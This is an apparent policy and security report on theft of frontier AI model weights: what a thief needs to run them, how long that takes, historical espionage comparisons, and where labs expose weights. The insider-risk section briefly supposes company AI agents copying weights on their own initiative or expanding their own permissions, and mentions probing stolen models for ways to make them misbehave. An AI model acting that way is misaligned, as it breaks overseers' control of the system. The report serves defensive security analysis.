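The architecture definition specifies the calculations to do with the weights and their order. A thief could work out much of it from the weight files. When xAI published its Grok-1 model in March 2024, the weights came as 770 files totalling 296 GB, according to the University of Kentucky's *Grok-1 Weights Released*. Such files include a table with a row for each token in the vocabulary and a column for each number the model uses to represent a token. A thief could learn from the table's dimensions alone that Grok-1 has a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens and a width of 6,144 numbers per token.

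Other settings can't be worked out from the size of the files. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. According to the cloud company Spheron, it has 896 experts and uses 16 at a time. An engineer with the weights could count the experts but would not know how many to use at a time. The engineer could try likely values and keep the one with which the model best predicts ordinary text, though this gets slower when several settings are unknown at once.

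The tokeniser converts text into token numbers and back. It is usually a small separate file, and without it the model's output is a string of numbers. Assistants also use special tokens to mark where a user's message starts or where reasoning ends. The open-source inference engine vLLM has a tokeniser mode, a reasoning parser and a tool-call parser specifically for DeepSeek V4, as vLLM's published launch instructions show.

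Developers compress weights to save memory, so a thief's software has to decode the compressed numbers correctly. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) says that large production models typically use 4 or 8 bits per weight. Older chips may not handle a new 4-bit format directly.

The last piece of software splits the model across chips and passes results between them. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) says the company's models were too large for single chips and ran across "tens of chips or more". A thief can write this code from scratch, and it doesn't have to resemble the developer's.

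| Needed to run the model | Can the thief get it from the weights? | Does it come with stolen inference code? |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Mostly, apart from some settings | Yes |
| Tokeniser | Not usually | Usually |
| Number format | Partly | Yes |
| Code that splits the model across chips | No | Yes, for the developer's chips |
| Enough memory | No | No |
| Harness | No | Not usually, since it is a separate program |

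*CloakLM* (2026) proposes that developers make weights harder to read by obfuscating their layout in a chip's memory. It covers only models in service, whose weights stay the same across millions of requests. It leaves training to future work, so the method would not protect an unfinished checkpoint.

### How many chips one copy takes

At 8 bits (one byte) per weight, a model with a trillion parameters takes up 1,000 GB. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 GB of memory, so a server with eight of them has 1,128 GB, enough to hold the model with 128 GB to spare.

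| Bits per weight | Size of a trillion parameters | Left over on 8 H200s | Left over on 16 H200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,000 GB | Does not fit | 256 GB |
| 8 | 1,000 GB | 128 GB | 1,256 GB |
| 4 | 500 GB | 628 GB | 1,756 GB |

The spare 128 GB is working memory, most of which goes to the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for the text the model has read and written so far. Engines also leave some memory unused as a safety margin. Yu (2026), in *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, used 92% of each chip's memory, and the same margin here would cut the 128 GB to about 38 GB. By vLLM's estimate, a million-token conversation needs about 90 GB of cache in a model designed like DeepSeek V3.2, but only about 10 GB in DeepSeek V4. A thief with one server could therefore run the model on short tasks but might run out of memory on long ones.

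Developers recommend more hardware for this reason. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2 Deployment Guide* sets a minimum of 16 H200s for its trillion-parameter model at 8 bits, with inputs of up to 256,000 tokens. At 4 bits, eight are enough, according to the *Kimi-K2-Thinking Deployment Guide*. Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM* reports that the 4-bit files of a later version, K2.6, take up 594 GB on disk and need about 640 GB of chip memory. A thief short of chips could also compress a stolen model to 4 bits, probably with some loss of quality.

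Bigger models need more chips, but not an impossible number. NVIDIA's *Kimi K3* instructions call for 32 H200 chips to run that model, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their models, but an unreleased model three times as large as K3 would need roughly 100 H200s to run a single copy. Any serious AI company has that many, and a criminal group might be able to rent them.

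### Running one copy or serving thousands of people

A thief who wants to use a stolen model to break into a few companies may need to run only one copy. A state that wants to run thousands of copies as AI researchers, or a company that wants to sell access to the model, has a harder engineering problem.

*Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) explains why such a model is hard to run efficiently. It describes how LMSYS, the group behind another open engine, SGLang, spread Kimi K2 over 128 H200 chips. Each token uses only a few experts, so the system has to process many requests together to keep the chips busy. Some experts still get more work than others, and moving data between servers takes a lot of time. A thief who handles these problems badly can still run the model, but gets fewer answers from the same chips.

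Software can make a large difference to how efficiently a model runs. In *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (2026), Shan, Quilici and Chen of the research firm SemiAnalysis tracked DeepSeek V4's performance for six weeks after its release. They report that better software alone raised the output of Nvidia's B200 chips by about 1.7 times for the same electricity. On AMD's chips, the gain was more than a hundredfold because the first version of the software was so poor.

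*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that running costs could make stolen weights less valuable. In its scenario, training costs stop growing while the computing used to answer questions grows 100-fold. Anyone who used a stolen model as widely as its developer does would then spend far more on running it than they had saved on training. That would matter much less to an intelligence service with a few valuable targets than to a company hoping to undercut the developer's prices.

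### Moving a model to different chips

The weights are numbers, so they work on any chip. The software is less portable, because engineers write the most demanding calculations as "kernels", small programs tuned to one type of chip. The wiring between chips also differs from one system to another. SemiAnalysis describes Amazon's largest Trainium2 servers as 64 chips in a three-dimensional grid, which is closer to the layout of Google's TPUs than to that of Nvidia's systems. Code that splits a model efficiently across chips in one layout may be slow on the other.

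The developer's choice of chips therefore affects how much work a thief has to do. Anthropic serves Claude on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia chips, with separate optimisations for each. A thief with Nvidia chips who stole Anthropic's Nvidia code along with the weights would have nothing to port. If the model ran only on TPUs, the same thief would need new kernels.

A model can run without custom kernels, though slowly. xAI wrote its example code for *Grok-1* in Google's JAX framework and deliberately made the expert layer inefficient so that people could check that the model worked without needing custom kernels. The code ran on ordinary graphics processors, but so slowly that the Vector Institute's *xAI just released a 314B MoE model called Grok-1. So what?* reports results in only three subjects of a standard knowledge test.

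Moving to Huawei's Ascend chips is a more realistic test for a Chinese thief. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026) reports that one line of code redirected Nvidia commands to Ascend, but the expert layer had to be rebuilt with Huawei's own functions. Moving from Ascend to graphics processors can also cause problems. Ascend could load all 256 experts of a layer as one block, while the graphics processor version had to split the block and keep a second copy.

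The most detailed account comes from Yu, at the Chinese University of Hong Kong in Shenzhen, who ran two versions of DeepSeek V4's smaller model on 16 Ascend 910 chips. Yu had to make 12 changes to the source code of Huawei's plug-in for vLLM and switch off several features that would have made the model faster. One fault corrupted the answers without an error message when the model was split into two stages. Other faults crashed the chips under heavy use. The model eventually matched or beat its reference scores on two tests of questions about images. Yu published the study 11 weeks after DeepSeek released the model, so the port took less time than that, though Yu had public code to start from.

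AI may be making such ports quicker. *From PyTorch to the NPU* (2026) describes agents that convert models for different chips, replace operations the new chip lacks and check the results. It also notes that Huawei's open-source community has built a similar tool for Ascend. The paper doesn't show that agents can port a secret frontier model, but a stolen model that runs slowly could help write the code to make it run faster.

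### How long outsiders take

Hobbyists ran Meta's LLaMA within days of its leak in 2023, but they had little to rebuild, since Meta had already published the design and the code for running it. New open-weight architectures are a better comparison for a stolen model, because inference engines have to add support for them.

When the developer helps, other groups' software can run a new model on release day. LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* (2026) announced that SGLang could run the model at launch, and thanked DeepSeek for its collaboration. The work included a new memory system for three kinds of cache and new kernels for 4-bit experts. Shan and colleagues confirmed that both SGLang and vLLM could run the model on Nvidia chips as soon as it was public. Huawei's own software also worked at release, and DeepSeek had designed the model partly for Huawei's Ascend chips. TrendForce reported that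 three other Chinese chip companies, Cambricon, Hygon and Moore Threads, also claimed release-day support.

LMSYS and Huawei must have started work before release day, however, and neither has said when. vLLM Ascend, the open-source plug-in that runs vLLM on Huawei chips, took longer. On 16 June, its *Release Notes* (2026) announced full support for DeepSeek V4 on the Ascend 950, about seven weeks after the model came out. Later notes still reported that memory use could grow until the service crashed.

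AMD's engineers had a version working on release day, but it produced only one or two tokens per second for each user, far slower than people read. They took 26 days to make it more than 100 times faster. A thief might similarly have a copy that technically works in the first week and a useful one in the first month.

Adding support for a model to other software can take much longer without the developer's help. When Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3-Next in September 2025, volunteers on the engine llama.cpp expected support to take months of specialised work, according to a summary in *Weekly Project News*. Another engine, vLLM, supported the same model with help from the Qwen team, Nvidia, IBM and Red Hat. The comparison is imperfect because llama.cpp has fewer paid engineers and is aimed at home computers.

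Volunteers now seem to be faster. LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) announced release-day support for a newer Qwen model on 26 August 2026. llama.cpp had support soon after the release, according to a minor blog, 0dev's *llama.cpp Merges Support for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next Model*. The newer model reused a design from earlier Qwen releases, which may be part of the reason. Unreleased models often build on their predecessors too, so a thief who had already got one of a company's models running would find the next one easier to run.

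### What a thief of an unreleased model has to do without

A team adding support for an open model has a published architecture, example code, a deployment guide and somebody to ask. Someone who steals an unreleased model has none of these unless they also steal the documents. The same is largely true for someone who steals a closed model already on sale, because developers keep the architecture of these models secret after release.

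Release mainly helps a thief check the stolen model's answers, by putting the same questions to the official service and comparing the results. For an unreleased model, the thief can compare results only with any test scores that the developer has published or the thief has stolen.

A badly rebuilt model can seem to work. Nvidia's engine, TensorRT-LLM, treated every DeepSeek V4 model as having a width of 4,096, but the larger model has a width of 7,168. At first, a check in the engine stopped the larger model from running. Nvidia's engineers removed the check, and for more than a week the default settings gave corrupted answers without crashing. Shan and colleagues found and fixed the fault.

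Developers make similar mistakes with models they know well. In August 2025 an error on TPUs made Claude occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Another bug sometimes dropped the most probable next token. Anthropic took days to weeks to withdraw the faulty changes. Its tests had not detected the decline in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A thief might never notice such a small fault and instead conclude that the model was not as good as its reputation.

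### How much the harness matters

A model can also do badly because it has the wrong harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out.

With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one step to the next and condenses the earlier part of a long conversation ("compaction"). Its best run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best run with the Standard harness.

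OpenAI had seen the same effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that retaining reasoning and using compaction raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model used a sixth of the output tokens. ARC Prize's harness had discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning.

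A thief who ran Astra's weights in a plain harness could therefore badly underestimate the model. But the thief might be able to improve on the 62.7% score without OpenAI's harness, because OpenAI described both settings publicly five weeks before it released Astra, and an engineer could probably build rough versions in days. Someone running the weights can also read and save the model's private reasoning, which customers can't see.

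The 37-point gap also comes from a single test, in which remembering earlier moves is unusually important. The harness would matter less for a short question and perhaps more for a week of programming. The thief may not know what kind of harness the developer used to train an unreleased model, and would have to find out by trial and error. For programming, the thief could start with an existing tool, such as the Claude Code source that Anthropic accidentally exposed.

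### Time from theft to use

The table gives rough estimates of how long each kind of thief would need. They assume that the thief has a complete, finished model and that the state-backed laboratory and the company already have suitable chips. "Useful" means that one copy gives correct answers at a reasonable speed.

| Task | State-backed laboratory | AI company | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|---|
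| Useful copy, with stolen inference code and the same type of chip | Days | Days | Weeks |
| Useful copy from the weights alone, on the same type of chip | Two to six weeks | Two to eight weeks | Months, if ever |
| Useful copy from the weights alone, on a different type of chip | One to three months | One to four months | Probably never |
| Basic harness | Days | Days | Days to weeks |
| Efficient service for thousands of users | One to three more months | One to three more months | Unlikely, and rarely needed |

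The estimates for the same type of chip rest mainly on AMD's 26 days and the week or more that Nvidia's error went unnoticed. The estimates for a different type of chip rest on the seven weeks for Huawei's plug-in and Yu's limit of 11 weeks. All of these teams had public documentation, which a thief would lack, so the true figures could be higher. They could also be lower, because a state could assign more engineers than Yu had and AI now does more of the engineering work.

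A state-backed laboratory differs from a good AI company mostly in its other resources. It can ask chip makers for help, and its spies may be able to go back for a missing tokeniser or settings file. For the criminal group, lack of skill is a bigger obstacle than lack of memory. It could hire an engineer, sell the weights to somebody more capable, or publish them. If the weights became public, volunteers around the world would work on running them, and the group could use the result.

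The earlier calculation of months saved assumed that the thief would need one month to get the model running, which is reasonable for a strong laboratory with familiar chips. On that assumption, stealing a model six weeks before release saves 4.5 months for rivals who are four months behind. Stealing the inference code too might cut the delay to a week and raise the saving to more than five months. A difficult move to other chips could take three months and reduce the saving to 2.5. A developer that cannot rule out the theft of its weights can therefore still gain some time by storing its inference code and tokeniser separately and protecting them as well as it protects the weights.

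## What did states gain by stealing weapon and aircraft designs early?

The Soviet Union probably got its own atomic bomb one to two years sooner by stealing the design of the American plutonium bomb. That is the best-documented theft of a weapon design that was not yet in use. Thefts of aircraft designs are harder to judge, because the thieves' aircraft differed from the originals and nobody knows how long the thieves would have taken without the stolen designs. No theft of frontier model weights has been confirmed, so these cases are the nearest evidence of what an early theft is worth.

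### Klaus Fuchs and the plutonium bomb

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, worked at the American bomb laboratory at Los Alamos from August 1944 as part of a British team. In June 1945 he gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, according to MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995). The United States tested the bomb on 16 July and dropped another of the same design on Nagasaki on 9 August. The Soviet Union tested its version on 29 August 1949, about 50 months after Fuchs handed over the description.

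The first official American estimate of the time saved came from *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a report by the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which concluded that Fuchs and three others had together advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. A later US Department of Energy history, OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, draws on several historians and puts the gain at 12 to 18 months or more. Georgii Flerov, a Soviet physicist who had warned Stalin about the bomb in 1942, said late in life that the spies had saved "maybe one or two years at most", according to Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017).

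These people had different reasons to slant their answers. Congress was responding to a scandal, while Soviet scientists wanted credit for their own work. According to History Today's *Catching Fuchs*, some former Soviet intelligence officers claimed in the 1990s that their information had been responsible for the bomb's success, and the scientists were so angry that they published the secret record. In *The Khariton version* (1993), Yuli Khariton, who had led the design team, and Smirnov also rejected the claim that spies rather than physicists had made the bomb. Because people with such different interests gave similar figures, one to two years is fairly believable.

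If the estimate is right, without spies the Soviet Union would have tested a bomb between about August 1950 and August 1951. This fits a 1946 CIA estimate, cited by History Today, that a Soviet bomb was possible from 1950.

Much of the saving came from avoiding dead ends. The United States had built three plants to produce bomb-grade uranium, each using a different method, and one method proved far better than the others. Fuchs had worked on that method and passed on what he knew. The Soviet team could also try fewer approaches to designing the bomb itself.

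Soviet engineers still had to build a nuclear industry, train its workers and repeat most of the experiments. *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996) reprints a longer study, written with Spinardi, that describes this work. When Khariton asked for 70 people for the first Soviet weapons laboratory, officials asked why he needed so many. He eventually needed many times that number, and in 1948 the programme brought in an experienced mechanical engineer to lead the engineering.

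### How much did it help to steal the design early?

Fuchs's report would probably have kept most of its value if he had delivered it after the first American test. Lavrenti Beria, who had recently taken charge of the Soviet bomb programme, received a detailed plan to copy in October 1945, according to Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root*. By then the war was over, and two months had passed since the United States first used the bomb. Soviet plutonium production was still years away, so the Soviet test might have happened at about the same time even if the report had arrived a few months later.

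The American test also made the stolen design more valuable. In June 1945 nobody knew whether the design would work, but the bombing of Nagasaki showed that it did. Khariton's team had begun work on its own bomb, but decided that copying the American one would be safer.

In September 1941, Soviet intelligence in Moscow received reports of British and American discussions about a possible atomic bomb, nearly a year before the US Army set up the Manhattan Project. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that British and American physicists had suddenly stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin about it in April 1942. Yet the Soviet Union started only a small wartime project. Because Stalin did not make the bomb a national priority until after Hiroshima, four years after the first reports, the early warning sped up the Soviet program by much less than four years.

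Theodore Hall, another physicist at Los Alamos, made the stolen material more useful by giving Soviet intelligence information that partly confirmed what Fuchs had provided, though neither knew that the other was spying. Confirmation matters to a thief who can't easily test a design and may suspect that its owner planted a false one.

### Why a detailed plan was not enough

MacKenzie and Spinardi explain the slow copying partly by tacit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* gives their definitions of explicit and tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge is anything that people can put into words or symbols, and therefore store and copy. Tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, is what nobody has put into words, and perhaps nobody can. People usually learn it through practice or by working with someone who has it. A spy who photographs a plan doesn't get the engineer's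 judgement about which small fault will ruin a casting.

The physicists who started the American project underestimated this practical work. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised a friend not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy once the plutonium was available. The laboratory's first plans provided for a few dozen people, but less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000.

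If tacit knowledge matters, a country that copies a bomb from documents should have to repeat much of the original work, and its copy may differ from the original. MacKenzie and Spinardi tested this against the history of several weapons programmes, and the table uses their dates.

| Country | Start | First test | Years | Help from an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | Early British research |
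| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Stolen plans, but no one who had worked on the American bomb |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, and a manual they wrote from memory |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | Some experience with nuclear materials; no known attempt to copy a bomb |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Soviet training and equipment, and shredded papers on bomb design |

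Britain took longer to build an atomic bomb than the United States had, even though more than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Fuchs, who had kept an unusually good record of the design for the Soviet Union, helped Britain to reconstruct it, but the British still changed it twice before their first test. They had not taken part in every aspect of the original work, so they knew what the finished parts should be like but not always how to make them.

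France, which did not try to copy a bomb, took as long as Britain to build its first. This suggests that having the design did not determine how quickly a country could build its first bomb. It doesn't prove that plans are useless, because the countries had different budgets and priorities, and France started later, when more information was public.

In a later case, China gave Pakistan bomb blueprints and enough uranium for two bombs in 1982, according to news reports cited by Dennis in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), an article in a CIA journal. Dennis thinks the gift barely sped up Pakistan's programme, because its engineers still had to learn how to build a bomb.

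### Objections to the tacit knowledge argument

MacKenzie and Spinardi also acknowledge evidence against the importance of tacit knowledge. The first tests by the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all succeeded, although most of these countries had little or no personal contact with experienced bomb designers. The two most embarrassing failures were American. Livermore, the second US weapons laboratory, had access to all of Los Alamos's written knowledge, but its first bomb in 1953 was so weak that it left the test tower standing. Livermore had deliberately tried something new, so its failures show that inexperienced designers can go wrong, but not that they would have failed to copy a proven bomb.

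An American experiment in the 1960s is another challenge, because it suggests that secrecy protected the basic bomb design less than governments had hoped. Livermore asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from public information, as Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts. The laboratory judged their design workable. But they only had to design a bomb, and most of the difficulties in the Soviet and British programmes came from building one.

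Tacit knowledge is also hard to separate from other causes of delay. The Soviet Union had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war, which would have taken years even with perfect instructions. Spinardi (1998) adds in *Nuclear Weapons Experts* that people's views on the importance of tacit knowledge tend to match their interests. Weapons designers, for instance, may benefit from saying that nobody can replace them.

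Dennis takes a more moderate position, which fits the evidence better. A country that lacks practical experience will probably fail more often at first, spend more and take longer, but it won't necessarily stop. He also points out that know-how can be built into equipment. Copying DNA once required a technician with rare skill, but now a laboratory can buy a machine to do it.

### The F-35 and Chinese fighters

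In 2016 Su Bin, a Chinese aviation businessman, pleaded guilty in a US court to conspiring with hackers in China to steal data on American military aircraft between 2008 and 2014. According to prosecutors, the targets included the F-35, a stealth fighter that first entered service in July 2015. China flew the J-31, a stealth fighter of similar shape, in October 2012.

The J-31's resemblance to the F-35 suggests copying, but it is weak evidence of what engineers learned from stolen files, because they can copy an aircraft's outer shape from photographs. The J-31 also has two engines, while the F-35 has one, and the first J-31 flew with Russian engines. There appears to be no reliable public estimate of how much time the stolen files saved.

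Gilli and Gilli (2018) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that stealing designs for modern fighters no longer saves much time or money. Before the First World War, Germany could build a battleship comparable to Britain's Dreadnought. Military technology has since become far more complex, and a modern fighter depends on a huge number of parts and a great deal of software working together. A country that obtains the designs still needs the factories, materials and experience to build the aircraft.

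They found that China had particular trouble with jet engines. A nearly correct copy of an engine may be useless. They explained in The Washington Post that deviations of a tenth of a millimetre can matter in engine parts. The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) adds that even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a fighter with only one engine.

The American F-117 stealth aircraft also suggests a disadvantage of stealing a design early. Its engineers estimated that the last 10% of the work accounted for 40% of the cost, so a thief who copied the files just before that stage would miss some of the most expensive lessons. But Gilli and Gilli note that stolen information can be decisive for a country that has reached this final stage itself and needs a specific detail, such as exactly how to make one material.

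Their article prompted an exchange in the same journal, published as *Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019). One objection to the argument is that an imitation can be worth having even if it isn't as good as the original. A witness in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology* (2014) said most Chinese weapons were not as good as the best Western ones, but were good enough for many buyers and much cheaper. He credited investment, better manufacturing and "a healthy dose of espionage".

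Gilli and Gilli's evidence is also several years old. China has since flown its J-20 stealth fighter with Chinese engines, so engine problems delayed China but did not stop it. This fits Dennis's view of missing know-how better than the claim that imitation saves no time. It is unclear how much of the progress came from theft, since China also spent heavily on its own research.

### Concorde and the space shuttle

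There is stronger evidence that the Soviet Union stole information about Concorde than that it benefited from the theft. In 1965 French police arrested the head of the Soviet airline Aeroflot's Paris office, who had documents about the Anglo-French airliner. The Soviet Tu-144 first flew on 31 December 1968, two months before Concorde. The two aircraft looked alike, but designers solving the same aerodynamic problem may reach similar answers, and important parts of the wing and engine layout differed. How much the Tu-144's designers copied is still disputed.

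Stolen documents may have helped the Soviet Union fly the Tu-144 before Concorde flew, but this did not bring it a lasting advantage or a successful airliner. The Tu-144 carried passengers for only about seven months, from November 1977 to June 1978, while Concorde carried them from 1976 to 2003.

The Soviet space shuttle, Buran, is better evidence of the risks of copying an untested idea than of what theft can gain, because its designers could learn a great deal from public NASA documents. It flew once, without a crew, in November 1988, more than seven years after the American shuttle first flew. Soviet engineers changed the American design by moving the main engines from the shuttle to the launch rocket.

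The Soviet government approved its Buran shuttle in 1976, partly because it feared that the American shuttle had a military purpose. The American shuttle had not yet flown, so the Soviet Union committed itself to an expensive machine before it could find out whether the original was a good investment. The American shuttle later cost far more to operate than NASA had promised. The Buran programme ended in 1993.

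### When a stolen design is wrong

In 1946 Fuchs also attended a Los Alamos meeting on an early plan for a hydrogen bomb (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025). That plan later proved unworkable, and the Americans did not find a workable design until 1951, after his arrest. A thief who followed the early plan closely could have wasted years on it.

Soviet scientists spent time on a similar approach, but they also worked on another design of their own. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi, the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear weapon in 1953, a year after the United States. It is still unclear whether the stolen information helped Soviet scientists by drawing attention to the subject or delayed them by sending them in the wrong direction, but pursuing more than one design at least limited any delay.

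Fuchs's spying may also have led the United States to speed up its own weapons work. Four days after Fuchs signed a confession in January 1950, President Truman directed the US Atomic Energy Commission to continue work on the hydrogen bomb. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, it is unclear whether the case affected that decision, but it definitely influenced a second directive. Stealing a design may therefore gain a country a year but then lead its opponent to work faster.

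### Preparing to defend against a weapon

A state can use a stolen design to find a weapon's weaknesses and prepare a defence, even if it never builds the weapon itself. Adolf Tolkachev, a Soviet radar engineer, passed documents to the CIA until his arrest in 1985. They described radars and missiles for Soviet aircraft, including some still in development. The United States could use these documents to plan countermeasures before it faced the weapons.

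Early theft matters most when the goal is to counter a design rather than copy it. A country that learns about a radar five years before its deployment may have time to adapt its own aircraft. The F-35 data could have helped China in a similar way, even if none of it went into a Chinese fighter, but there is no public evidence of how much it helped.

### How far the comparison applies to model weights

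People who write about AI often compare it to nuclear weapons. *Notes on Dark Sun*, a forum post about a book on the hydrogen bomb, compares today's race to develop AI with the American and Soviet race to build the bomb, noting that secrets leak and computing is a bottleneck in both. But the comparison can understate how useful stolen weights are, because Fuchs handed over instructions for making a bomb, while weights are the finished product.

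The Soviet Union needed about four years and a new industry to turn Fuchs's report into one bomb. A strong laboratory that stole a finished model's weights could probably get a useful copy running within about three months, then duplicate the file at almost no cost.

A thief who copies a model's weights has nothing to manufacture, but a state that copies a stolen weapon must still build it, even with a complete example to work from. In 1944 three American B-29 bombers landed in the Soviet Far East, and the Soviet Union kept them. Its engineers could study and take apart complete aircraft, but they had to manufacture thousands of parts, and their copy, the Tu-4, did not fly until May 1947.

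The need for tacit knowledge also protects a finished model less than it protects a bomb design. Training a frontier model takes a lot of judgement about data, experiments and faults, but much of the benefit of that judgement is already in the weights. A thief can use the model without knowing how its developers trained it, much as a laboratory can use a DNA-copying machine without the skill of the people who invented the method.

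The comparison with Britain's bomb is more apt if the thief wants to build the next model. A laboratory without the developer's experience could use the best model in the world and still be unable to train its successor.

Imperfect copies of models are also more useful than imperfect copies of aircraft. A fighter whose engine fails once in a thousand flights is dangerous to fly, but a stolen model that gives a wrong answer once in a thousand attempts could still write most of a program or find a flaw in a computer system. The thief can often check the answer and try again.

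A thief can also test a stolen model much sooner. The Soviet Union could not test its copy of the plutonium bomb until it had produced enough plutonium, and discovering a bad design then would have been a serious setback. A laboratory can test a stolen model on a few hundred problems the day it gets the model running. If the model is poor, the laboratory has lost weeks rather than years. Such tests may miss hidden faults, but they greatly reduce the risk of spending years on a bad design like that of the early hydrogen bomb.

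Theft is less valuable as advance warning of what is possible in AI, because rivals can often get that warning from a company's own announcements. In 1941, by contrast, the Soviet Union needed spies to learn that Britain and the United States were considering an atomic bomb.

Preparing countermeasures remains a good reason to steal a model early. A thief could study an unreleased model in private to find weaknesses, including ways to make it misbehave. If the developer later released a model with the same or similar weights, it would probably still have some of those weaknesses, and the thief could exploit them from the first day. Further training before release could remove some of them, just as engineers may fix a fault in an aircraft before it enters service.

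Models lose their value much faster than aircraft, so delay hurts a thief more. If a country takes two extra years to copy a fighter that it will then use for 40 years, the delay equals 5% of the aircraft's service life. If a stolen model puts a laboratory six months ahead of where it would otherwise be, spending two months getting the model to run uses up a third of the advantage. The F-35 data was still useful years after hackers began stealing it, but a model from several years ago would be worth very little today.

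Governments would also have less time to react to stolen weights than to a stolen bomb design. Dennis argues that the time a country needs to learn how to build a bomb gives others a chance to respond. MacKenzie and Spinardi note that US intelligence could follow even South Africa's small, secret bomb programme in reasonable detail. A laboratory that already has enough chips could use a stolen model without building anything, so it might use the model for months before anyone outside noticed.

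## Where inside a laboratory are unreleased models exposed?

Unreleased models are most exposed in research clusters, where staff and AI agents copy, alter and test the weights. Servers that only answer queries are easier to defend, because their users never need access to the weights. Known security incidents at AI companies mostly involved internal messages, documents, source code and unauthorised queries. Nobody has reported that any of them exposed a frontier model's weights.

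### Production servers and research clusters

A production server takes in text from users, runs a finished model on it and sends text back. Because this interface is narrow, the developer can record every request, limit how much text leaves and block all other traffic. A few engineers need access to the model's files to keep the service running, but users don't. The same arrangement works for an unreleased model when employees only want to use it, for example to write code.

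A research cluster is a large group of chips on which staff train models and run experiments, and much of this work requires direct access to the weights. Training software saves checkpoints and reloads them after a fault. A researcher who makes a helpful-only version has to read one set of weights and write another. Someone studying how a model reaches its answers has to inspect the numbers inside it while it runs. Researchers often do this work with code they wrote the same week, and code that can load the weights can usually copy them too. A developer that allowed only a short list of requests would stop much of this research.

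Outsiders have more possible routes to a production server than to a research cluster. A popular model runs in many data centres, some of which belong to other companies, and anyone can send it requests over the internet. A research cluster does not need to accept requests from the public. However, an employee, or an intruder using an employee's account, can usually do more in a research cluster than on a production server.

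### Who and what can reach an unreleased model

Access to a model can mean being able to query it, fine-tune it or copy its weights. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers count the people at each of these levels separately, and that the counts cover the weights of retired models that are still highly capable. Developers don't publish such counts, so the table below is based on what each group needs for its work.

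| Who or what | Access the work requires | Main danger to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | Queries for most; the weights for those who train, alter or serve the model | An employee who steals them, or an intruder using an employee's account |
| Contractors and vendors | Usually queries, often through the vendor's own systems | Small if they have only queries, but the developer has less control over a vendor's security |
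| Cloud hosts | Physical control of servers that hold the weights | The host's staff, or an intruder in the host's systems |
| Outside evaluators | Queries, often with safeguards off | Small unless the evaluator also receives the weights |
| Early partners | Queries | Small unless the partner runs its own copy |
| The company's AI agents | Code, computing power and sometimes training systems | An agent that copies the weights on its own initiative or for an intruder |

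Employees are the hardest group to defend against, because some of them need the weights to do their jobs. Klaus Fuchs, who gave away the design of the atomic bomb, also had authorized access to it. An employee might steal a model out of grievance or ideology, or for a foreign government. Background checks help, but Delaney and colleagues warn that even the best vetting can't eliminate the risk, and that foreign agents are particularly difficult to catch. They quote Anthropic's admission in February 2026 that it would need to invest more in security than it had so far to defend against sophisticated insiders.

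AI agents that automate research also pose a risk, because they need extensive access to the company's code, training systems and computing power. Delaney and colleagues want developers to report whether their agents can run commands, merge code that no person has reviewed, or expand their own permissions. Even an agent that wouldn't act against the company on its own can be dangerous, because an intruder who can give it instructions may be able to use its permissions.

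### What the known incidents exposed

In 2023, a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed the company's latest technology. The New York Times, which revealed the incident in July 2024, reported that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI had told its staff about the break-in in April 2023 but did not tell the public. It believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

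Anthropic lost similar material in October 2026, during a security test. The company pays outside researchers, including a start-up called Cathedral, to find flaws in its systems. Cathedral first spent several days looking for a way into Anthropic's own software, according to UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours*. Cathedral then tried business software that Anthropic buys from other companies, and its AI agents got in through that software in less than 12 hours. They reached salary information, meeting transcripts and messages about advanced AI models.

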